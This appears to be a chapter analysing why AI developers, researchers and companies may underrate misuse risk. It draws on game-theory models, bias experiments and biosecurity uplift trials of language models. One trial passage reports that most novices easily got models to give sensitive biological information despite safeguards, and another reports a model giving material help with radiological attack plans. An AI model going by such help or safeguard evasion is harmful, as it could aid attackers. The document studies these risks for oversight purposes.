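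When the reviewer can only approve or block, a developer's interest in releasing too much can lead to over-restriction. The developer in the table wants approval for every risk below 10%. They will therefore describe a system at 5% just as they would one at 0.001%, so "safe" means only "below 10%". If the reviewer considers every value in that range equally likely, the average risk is 5%, far too high to approve. A more trusting reviewer might consider each tenfold range between 0.001% and 10% equally likely, but the average would still be about 1.1%, more than 20 times the reviewer's threshold and slightly above society's. Even a reviewer with no stake would then block a system whose true risk was 0.001%, and society would lose a release worth almost 100 units.

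Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, similarly finds that advice from someone who readily recommends an action is of little use to a person inclined against it. A warning from the same adviser is much more useful. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert leaders to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If the developer in the example calls their system dangerous, the risk is above 10%, and everyone should want to block it. This reasoning fails if the developer has something to gain by sounding alarmed.

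Sobel and Crawford also showed, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. If the developer had to bear half the harm, its report would be more informative. "Safe" would mean "below 1%", and the trusting reviewer's average would fall to about 0.14%. A reviewer with no stake would then approve, but the reviewer in the table would still block, because 0.14% is nearly three times their threshold.

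Cheap talk is the wrong model if the reviewer can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Under those conditions, the developers with the safest systems have a reason to show their test results. The next safest then have a reason to follow, because a reviewer would otherwise group them with everyone who stayed silent. Silence becomes a bad sign, but only if reviewers know that the results exist. The argument also does not help a developer who never ran the tests.

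### Many developers, or many vetoes

Dangerous releases can also happen too often when nobody has a stake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want only the common good and can each take some step alone. Each member estimates the step's value with a random error, as likely to be too high as too low. A harmful step will happen if just one member overestimates its value enough to take it. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic member, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

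If each of N people has a chance q of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If 20 teams could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

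A conflict of interest makes the problem worse. If a stake in release raised each team's chance of error from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one released the system would rise from 64% to 88%. Removing every such stake would only bring it back to 64%. To reduce it further, each team could demand stronger evidence before acting, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than their own estimate because the winner is usually the person who overestimated most. In a simple case, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that someone deciding alone should act if their estimate of the value is above zero. If two people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of their errors, and if four are, at least 1.

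The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when any one member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If 20 reviewers could each veto a good project, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, at least one would block it 64% of the time, even if none of them were unusually cautious or afraid of blame.

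Vetoes also stop bad projects, and that protection has to be weighed against the good projects they block. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of combining two judges' decisions. Suppose each judge independently accepts 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. If either judge can approve a project alone, 99% of good projects and 19% of bad ones pass. If both must approve, 81% of good projects and 1% of bad ones pass.

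The choice between the arrangements depends on what should happen when the judges disagree. With judges this reliable, a split vote is equally likely for a good project and a bad one, so the answer depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm they do. If a good project is worth 100 units and a bad one does 10,000 units of harm, requiring both approvals is better when bad projects make up more than about 1% of proposals, and letting either judge approve is better below that. A rule that suits a field where one proposal in 20 is dangerous would therefore be too strict for a field where only one in 1,000 is.

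Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote also does well. With 20 independent reviewers, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a billion. But Bostrom and colleagues also warn that a vote among the teams able to release a system would leave out any that had thought it too dangerous to build, so the voters would lean towards release from the start.

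*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, questions whether unilateral action needs restraining. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar objection, that progress has often come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had first imagined a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of it. Similarly, if reviewers restrict AI too much, a few developers who act without permission might do good on balance, but that would depend on which systems they happened to release.

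### What the model leaves out

The 64% figure assumes that errors are independent, and often they aren't. Twenty teams that rely on the same flawed test may all be wrong. If their errors coincided completely, the chance of a wrongful release would be 5%, no higher than for a single team. A majority vote would also be wrong 5% of the time, so shared errors weaken both the curse and the benefit of voting. Stakes are a likely source of shared errors, because developers who all profit from release will tend to favour it. Bostrom and colleagues expect voting to reduce bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

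Reputation is also hard to fit into fixed shares. It can raise h, as it does for a reviewer who fears blame, but it also connects one decision to the next. A developer who calls a dangerous system safe may lose the reviewer's trust, which gives them a reason to be honest. But the penalty is weak when disasters are rare. At a risk of 5%, the developer would get away with the false report 19 times out of 20.

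The model also assumes that people ignore everyone's interests but their own. If they also give weight w to the benefit and harm to society as a whole, their threshold becomes ((b + w)/(h + w)) × (B/H). With a weight of 0.1, the developer's threshold falls from 10% to 4% and the reviewer's rises from 0.05% to 0.37%, so the gap between them shrinks from 200-fold to 11-fold. A little concern for society can therefore offset much of a conflict of interest, and it may help to explain why Evo 2's developers accepted a weaker model. However, someone who cares deeply about the public could still release a dangerous system in good faith if they put the risk at a tenth of its true value.

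Finally, the model allows only a choice between releasing now and never releasing, although a developer can usually wait. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible. A developer who waits can still release later, so waiting is valuable when there is more to learn about the risk. Suppose that a system's risk is either 0.1% or 1.5%, with equal chances. The average is 0.8%, which is below society's threshold, and releasing the system now would bring an expected gain of 20 units. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal the true risk but reduce the benefit from 100 units to 90. The developer would then release the system only if the risk were 0.1%, for a gain of 80 units, so the expected gain from waiting is 40 units. This is twice the expected gain from releasing now, even though releasing now passes the test of B against p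 × H. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the danger.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the system would have helped develop a medicine, releasing it later does not help the patients who died in the meantime. A reviewer who bears little of that loss will tend to delay release too long, while a developer who loses sales during testing will tend to release too early.

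## Why individual researchers underrate the misuse of their own work

There are reasons to expect researchers both to accept too much risk from their own work and to underestimate that risk. Publishing brings them personal rewards, which make them willing to tolerate more danger. Experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that a personal stake also leads people to underestimate risk, even when they are trying to be accurate.

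### Credit, priority and the rival down the road

Selgelid's point that scientists need publications to advance their careers also applies to AI researchers, including many in companies. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane notes that job advertisements often ask for first-author papers at leading conferences, and that corporate laboratories sometimes consider publications when deciding on promotions. The field also expects authors to put their code and models online so that others can check and build on the results. A researcher who withholds a model therefore risks losing some of the credit even if the paper is published.

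Credit goes mainly to whoever publishes first, so researchers have a reason not to wait. If a team's rivals are on average a year away from the same result and could reach it at any moment, delaying publication for three months to assess misuse gives the rivals about a 22% chance of getting there first (1 − e^−0.25). Society loses little in that case, since it gets the result from the rivals, but the team may lose most of the credit for years of work.

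Rivals also give researchers an excuse to publish. If someone else will publish anyway, holding back seems to achieve nothing, and sometimes that is true. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, observed that while OpenAI, Facebook and Microsoft were withholding the full versions of hazardous models, free websites were offering similar services. One of them, the Allen Institute's Grover, would write fake news on any topic.

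The argument that someone else would publish anyway applies to benefits as well as harms. Suppose a release would bring 100 units of benefit and 150 of expected harm, and there is an 80% chance that someone else will publish the same thing at once if the researcher doesn't. The researcher's decision then accounts for only 20 units of benefit and 30 of harm, so the release is still a mistake. It is easy to discount only the harm, and a researcher who does so will compare 100 with 30 and strongly favour release. Discounting the harm more heavily than the benefit is justified only if attackers would find a substitute sooner than legitimate users, as in Commey's model. The career reward doesn't shrink when a rival is close, because it depends on publishing first.

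### Distance from the victims, and who joins the field

A researcher who judges misuse unlikely may never find out whether that was right, because an attacker has no reason to cite the paper. A weather forecaster, by contrast, learns the next day whether it rained. Shevlane describes a paper as one-way communication. The researcher hands over techniques to people who build applications, usually in other organisations, without knowing who they are or what they are building. Researchers receive citations and invitations for their work, but are rarely linked to any harm it causes. Hagendorff concedes that the bad effects of a technology can seldom be traced to a single paper, although he thinks some findings are almost certain to be abused.

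Decades can also pass between a piece of research and its misuse. Backpropagation, which neural networks use to learn from their errors, became widely known through a 1986 paper, but its importance emerged only after other researchers combined it with newer techniques and far more computing power. Its authors could hardly have listed the misuses of everything that now depends on it. Such a long delay can lead to honest ignorance as much as to bias, and it would affect even a researcher with no career at stake.

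People who think a line of research is dangerous are also less likely to go into it. This can make a whole field too optimistic even if nobody in it reasons badly. If students' estimates of the chance that a field's work will lead to a disaster are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, and the true figure is 5%, the students are right on average. But if only those who put the chance below 4% join, the field's average estimate will be 2%. The effect is weaker in AI than this suggests, since some people enter the field because they fear AI. One safety researcher told Shevlane that humanity should slow AI research down significantly.

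Self-selection makes it hard to tell whether a role changes what people believe. Practising lawyers overestimate their own side's chances, for example, but they may have taken the case because they believed in it. To rule this out, an experimenter has to assign the roles at random.

### The motorcycle case

In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran a bargaining experiment with several colleagues. Participants negotiated over a lawsuit in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they failed, the plaintiff would get the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same papers, $30,560. Before negotiating, participants guessed the judge's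 figure, and a close guess earned them money or points towards a grade.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a version with 98 business students working in pairs. Among the 26 pairs who negotiated without special instructions, plaintiffs' guesses of the award were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', a gap equal to about 70% of the actual award. Across the whole experiment, the gap averaged $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't.

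A plaintiff might name a high figure as a bargaining tactic. The payment for accuracy makes that less likely, but the best evidence comes from an earlier experiment. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and the economist Colin Camerer told some participants which side they were on before they read the case, and others only afterwards. About 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, against 6% of those who learned them later. Both groups knew their roles when they negotiated, so they had the same reasons to bluff, and if tactics explained the failures, both should have failed about as often. The result suggests that people who knew their side while reading gave more weight to the evidence that favoured it, and then believed their own reading. Babcock and Loewenstein also attribute the bias to selective evaluation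 of information in their review of this work, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997).

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the comparison in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and one of the statistical analyses favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success. Kaplan and Ruffle, in *The Self‐serving Bias and Beliefs about Rationality*, argue that most earlier experiments did not separate bias from strategic behaviour, and they found very little bias once they controlled for strategy. Their experiment, though, tested beliefs about how rational other people are, which leave less room for selective reading than 27 pages of conflicting testimony.

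Other experimenters gave participants no reason to bluff. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, asked 149 students to sketch a pleading for either the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. Once their work for that side had ended, the students received €5 if they correctly said how real judges had decided. Those who had argued for the prosecution were still 14 percentage points more likely to predict a conviction than those who had argued for the defence, and put the probability of guilt 16 points higher. They had mainly played down the evidence against their side. Raising the reward in a second experiment didn't remove the bias.

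Even a few minutes on one side can bias a person's judgement. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, assigned 391 law students to argue or judge a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. Most had held their roles for 40 minutes or less when they anonymously predicted the outcome. More than half of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it.

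Neither Spamann's students nor Engel and Glöckner's stood to gain from the answer their side preferred. A researcher who has spent two years arguing that a project is worthwhile may therefore still be biased even with no financial interest in it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* suggests this is partly because arguments people have made in one role come to mind more easily when they later judge the same matter in another. Someone who has written a grant application, a paper and a talk about a model's benefits has rehearsed the arguments for one side many times.

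These experiments were about lawsuits, and most of the participants were students. None of them estimated the chance that a stranger would misuse their work, so the results make a sincere bias among researchers plausible but don't measure it. The experiments are more directly useful for choosing remedies. In Spamann's, a reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference. Babcock and colleagues first tried telling negotiators about the bias, which had no effect because people expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. But when the researchers asked negotiators to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that settled rose from 65% to 96%.

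### What language researchers said about their own work

The closest thing to direct evidence from AI is a survey in *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023). It covered people who work on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, and ran from April to June 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 256 people who began the survey, 48 finished. Most were academics, and nearly all were based in Europe or North America.

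Of the researchers Kaffee and colleagues surveyed, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks they believed were hard to misuse, such as niche problems that "(hopefully) can't be generalised", but didn't explain how they could tell. Respondents thought about misuse mostly while planning a project and writing it up, and less after submitting the paper.

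The sample is too small to support fine comparisons, and it probably overstates concern, because people interested in misuse were more likely to finish a survey about it. Asked about the tasks they worked on, respondents readily named harms such as disinformation, surveillance and fraud, and those working on applications rated their tasks' vulnerability to misuse at 4.3 out of 5 on average. These answers don't show that researchers failed to see the danger. The survey did find a gap between concern and action, which could mean that researchers accept a risk they can see or that they don't know what to do about it. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support.

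### Impact statements at AI conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work on society, including possible harms. Like the exercise that worked so well in the motorcycle case, this made people write down the weaknesses of their own side. Shevlane, who conducted 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, found that it worked less well partly because authors were writing for the reviewers who would decide whether to accept the paper, whereas the negotiators had nothing to lose by being frank.

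An academic whom Shevlane calls KHAL told him that authors wanted to avoid anything that might annoy a reviewer. KHAL said it was hard enough to persuade a reviewer that a proof was correct, and asked of a disagreement about ethics, "are you really willing to have your paper tank over that?" KHAL thought authors therefore kept to uncontroversial subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Others told Shevlane that lawyers and public relations staff would check what industry researchers wrote, because a journalist could easily turn a frank admission into a headline.

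He also gives the example of a 2022 submission to ICLR, another leading conference, on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The researchers wrote that their work was relevant to building artificial general intelligence and that such a system might escape human control. A reviewer complained that the statement lacked nuance and asked them to address the specific implications of the paper. They replaced it with a statement that they could not foresee any negative social impact. The reviewer had a point, because one paper on simulated robots adds little to the danger of a future superhuman system. But the researchers had seen a risk and believed it worth mentioning, and the review process led them to say that they saw none. Unlike the participants in the bargaining experiments, whose misjudgement was sincere, they understated a risk they had recognised, though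 a reader of the published paper could not tell the difference.

Authors had little reason to fear rejection on explicitly ethical grounds. In 2020, NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers and rejected four for ethical reasons. In 2021, it rejected one for ethical reasons and nearly 7,000 on academic grounds. It also gave a best paper award in 2020 to the paper on GPT-3, a language model whose developer, OpenAI, had worried about its potential for misuse. However, a reviewer who dislikes an author's views on ethics can still mark the paper down for other reasons, and a count of ethical rejections would not include that. Shevlane argues that because rejection is too harsh for the conference to use often, ethics reviewers drifted towards problems that an extra paragraph could fix. When one paper presented a set of brain recordings for training AI to measure mental workload, the ethics review covered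 mainly data protection, not what people might do with headbands that measure how hard someone is thinking.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Kaffee and colleagues complained in 2023 that existing checklists didn't cover dual use, and proposed eight questions, including whether an ethics board had reviewed the work for it. Some forms now partly cover dual use, such as the protein-design paper's 2026 checklist, where the answer about safeguards was "N/A". A short answer gives reviewers less to object to, but it also lets an author skip the thinking that made listing weaknesses effective.

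### Interest, fear or lack of expertise

Thin statements are weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because an author with nothing to gain might have written the same thing. The NeurIPS organisers told researchers whose work was very theoretical or general that they could declare the discussion not applicable. Shevlane points out that this describes much of what the conference publishes, including papers that may turn out to matter most. He also doubts that authors have the time or expertise to say anything valuable about the effects of AI in general. Few computer scientists have studied how criminals or armies choose their tools, and it is hard to start while working to a deadline.

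These explanations predict different things, so an experiment could separate them. The table sets out what each would lead one to expect.

| If the cause is | Own work compared with similar work by others | Training in misuse | Hiding the statement from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving bias | Rated as safer | Helps little | Changes little |
| Fear of reviewers | Rated the same in private | Helps little | Makes statements franker |
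| Lack of knowledge or time | Rated the same, with errors in both directions | Improves statements | Changes little |

A conference could run much of this test cheaply. Before deciding on a paper, it could ask its authors for a private estimate of the misuse risk and compare that with what they wrote for reviewers. It could also ask them to rate a closely related paper by another team. Authors might be right to rate their own work as less risky, because they know more about it, so the conference would need independent experts with access to the same details as a benchmark. Giving a random half of the authors training in assessing misuse, and time to use it, would show how much ignorance contributes to low estimates.

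The existing evidence supports the last two rows better than the first. KHAL's account and the rewritten ICLR statement point to fear of reviewers, and the survey respondents' complaints about support point to a lack of means. The case for self-serving bias among AI researchers still rests mainly on evidence from lawsuits and mock trials. All three causes could affect the same author, and each produces statements that mention too little.

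### Reflection as a condition of funding

Stanford tried a different arrangement, the Ethics and Society Review, which requires researchers to consider a project's social risks before they receive funding. Applicants to an AI grant programme described the risks and how they would reduce them, then discussed their answers with a panel of faculty from several disciplines. The panel could ask for changes, but it aimed to improve projects more than to stop them. Dual use was among the problems it raised most often. Kaffee and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that such a board can influence proposals. In a 2021 evaluation by Michael Bernstein and his Stanford colleagues, 58% of respondents felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

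That is a better result than anyone has shown for conference statements, but the researchers reported it themselves, about a process that their colleagues ran and that they had to get through to receive their funding. There was no comparison group of projects that skipped the review. An influence on design could be anything from adding a paragraph about data to deciding not to release a model, and the figure doesn't separate out the changes that made misuse less likely.

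The timing may help explain the difference. An applicant wants the grant, but hasn't yet spent two years on the project or promised the results to anyone, and changing a plan is easier than withdrawing a finished paper. The bargaining experiments also suggest that people judge evidence more fairly before they have taken a side. But a proposal contains less to judge. Kaffee and colleagues note that harms are often easier to identify once the model or dataset exists, which is when its authors have the most to lose by finding them.

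## Why AI companies may play down misuse

A company that tests its own finished model has money at stake in the result. OpenAI, for example, governs its releases with a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, the company may not release a model with a "High" capability to cause severe harm until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends what the safeguards should be. A High rating can therefore delay a product, raise its running costs and irritate legitimate customers, while a lower rating does the company little harm unless somebody proves it wrong.

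A company can reach a lower risk rating without anyone falsifying anything, because a misuse test involves a series of choices with no agreed right answer. People who hope for a particular result can sincerely make each choice in its favour, as the students in the motorcycle case did when they interpreted ambiguous testimony.

### Where discretion enters

The company first decides which threat to test. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe Amazon's tests of an unreleased model on plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They found what they counted as material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. If Amazon had tested only biology, as most earlier trials did, it would have reported no material uplift.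 The choice of attacker also matters. Most trials recruit novices, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Testers have to draw out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A model will look weaker if it refuses questions, lacks tools such as web search, or has users who don't know how to prompt it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that language models working alone often outscored novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models, whereas a real attacker could practise for months.

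The company also chooses the baseline, such as people with only the internet or people with a rival's model. It chooses a statistical test, which determines how strong the evidence must be before a difference counts, and a danger level, which determines how large the difference must be to count as dangerous. It also decides what to publish and what to put in the summary.

Even if each of these six choices looks reasonable, their combined effect can be large. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each choice leaves a 90% chance that the evidence of danger is passed on to the next step. The evidence then has only a 53% chance (0.9^6) of reaching the reader.

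### The GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is a good case because the company published enough detail for outsiders to argue about. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Everyone had five hours for five written tasks from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Each covered one stage in making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release.

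Expert graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for expert participants and 0.25 for students, and the average completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41 points. It made no clear difference to innovation, the time each task took or how difficult participants found it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", and that the increase was too small to be conclusive.

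OpenAI made the study more likely to find a danger by training participants to use the model and giving the experts a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. But the model had no web browsing or data analysis tools, and participants worked alone, which made a danger harder to find. The students also had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The experts' larger gain may therefore be due as much to their version of the model as to their scientific training, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

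### The dispute over the correction

The most controversial choice was how OpenAI tested for statistical significance. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. But OpenAI used five measures on five tasks in two groups, which gives 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. If it divided by all 50, the threshold fell to 0.1%. None of the differences was significant after the correction. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, with no correction.

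Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of AI companies, objected that OpenAI had used the wrong test. The correction it applied guards against researchers who try dozens of unrelated hypotheses and report the one that happens to work. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and the answer was yes. Marcus also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times, and that on one task four of the 25 experts with the model reached OpenAI's level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. He thought the error was probably inadvertent.

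These last two points are weaker than they look. The odds of 1 in 32 assume that the five tasks are independent, but the same people did all five, so a group that happened to include better biologists would tend to lead on every one. The split of four experts to one could also be due to chance. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 would have reached that level anyway, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

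The correction can also be defended, because OpenAI had listed five measures without naming accuracy as the main one. Choosing accuracy after seeing the results would have been the kind of selection the correction exists to prevent. Walsh (2024), who described the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought even "mild uplift" might overstate the danger, because the participants only looked for information and never made anything.

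In a study this small, however, the correction makes a real effect much easier to miss. Suppose GPT-4 really raised scores by 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. With 25 people on each side, a single uncorrected test would detect it about 79% of the time, and a test at the 0.1% level only about 23% of the time. Whether to use the correction depends on how bad each kind of error is and how likely the effect was in the first place. If missing a real effect is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the uncorrected test does better unless the chance that the effect exists is below about 1%, and few people who read the scores would put it that low.

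OpenAI made a similar point, writing that false negatives may do much more harm than false positives in this kind of test, and that standard statistics are designed to avoid false positives. It published the scores, the footnote and the argument against its own method, so the study is poor evidence that it concealed a danger. But it chose the method that produced the reassuring headline and left the alternative result to a footnote. Naming total accuracy as the main outcome before the study began would have avoided most of the dispute.

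### Stricter ratings in 2025

Companies do not always resolve doubts in their own favour. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could no longer rule this out. Zhang and colleagues report that this was partly because, in Anthropic's own trials, the model gave novices notable help with plans for acquiring biological weapons.

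The following month Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology. In July OpenAI gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI too called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had treated inconclusive evidence in the GPT-4 study as a reason for further research, but now considered such evidence enough to require safeguards.

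The safeguards cost money. OpenAI describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for biological misuse, account suspensions, and teams of experts who try to break the defences. These measures also inconvenience biologists whose questions happen to look suspicious. But both companies released their models on the day they announced the ratings. The ratings show that a company will pay for safeguards when the evidence is uncertain, but that is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a release. A warning may also advertise a model's power, and some people suspected this of the warnings about GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

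Amazon's radiological result is a similar case. According to Gupta and colleagues, the company trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updated its content filters. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon published a paper about the first result, which it could have kept private. But it also set the criteria and ran the retest itself, so readers have to trust the company that the repair worked.

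### The trials of 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding uplift trial so far, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Only 5.2% of those with the models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

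The main result of the trial by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence of no uplift than it appears, because so few people succeeded that a trial of this size would have missed a doubling of the success rate more often than not. Participants with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A company could cite the main result to reassure people, while a critic could cite the later estimate to alarm them. Hong and colleagues limited their own discretion by registering the main outcome before the trial and reporting it first.

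The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems in virology, molecular biology and DNA design. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the models to provide sensitive information, despite the safeguards. The two trials are compatible if the models are better at explaining biology than at helping someone handle cells, but a company that ran only one would get a very different picture of its model depending on which it chose.

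Amazon's trial, with 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon, used much stricter rules for what counted as uplift. Gupta and colleagues required a difference to remain statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction and to equal at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to improve an existing plan. The GPT-4 result would have narrowly missed the 10% threshold even without a correction, since the experts gained 0.88 points and 10% of a scale from 1 to 10 is 0.9 points.

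Gupta and colleagues set their criteria in advance, which prevents a company from changing them after seeing the results. But criteria set in advance can still be too strict. If two tests each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and their errors are independent, requiring both to detect it lowers the chance to 64%. In the chemical part of the trial, the model improved some operational aspects of existing plans, such as avoiding detection, but the result did not count as material uplift because it met only part of the criteria. An attacker who needs help with only one of the two tasks would still benefit.

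The weakest of these trials supported the release of a model whose weights anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from a Chinese competitor. Plans written with Beam scored 0.4 on average, and those written with Kimi K3 scored 6.6. But 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 accounted for most of the difference.

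Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The experiment cannot establish this, because nobody in it worked without a model and the sample was too small. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Reflection AI acknowledged the small sample and treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. On another test, which covered laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, although the top five were within one percentage point of each other. More than half of expert biologists scored below 31% on questions matched to their own fields.

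Reflection AI nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its policy means the model adds no material danger compared with similar open models. The comparison makes some sense, because an attacker who can already download Kimi K3 gains little from a model that is no better. But under this rule a developer could give its lowest rating to a very dangerous model if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

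| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet only | Written answers | Accuracy up 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet only | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet only | Computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate |
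| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 people, most with some basic training | Internet only | Attack plans | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | 20 novices | A rival's model | Laboratory plan | Average score of 0.4, against 6.6 for the rival's model |

The two trials by outside researchers found the largest uplift and one of the smallest, so the table doesn't show companies consistently finding less. The trials differ more consistently in timing. Participants in the laboratory trial finished in August 2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, after the companies had released newer models. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules. A company in a hurry will therefore tend to rely on small, quick trials, which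 are more likely to miss a real effect.

### When outsiders test the same model

The best evidence of bias would be a company and an independent evaluator testing the same model for the same threat and reaching different conclusions. Not all of the nearest cases suggest that companies play down misuse. Shortly before OpenAI's GPT-4 study, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the help of language models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. OpenAI, which had a stake in the result, reported more uplift than RAND did, and suggested that its unrestricted model and larger sample might explain the difference.

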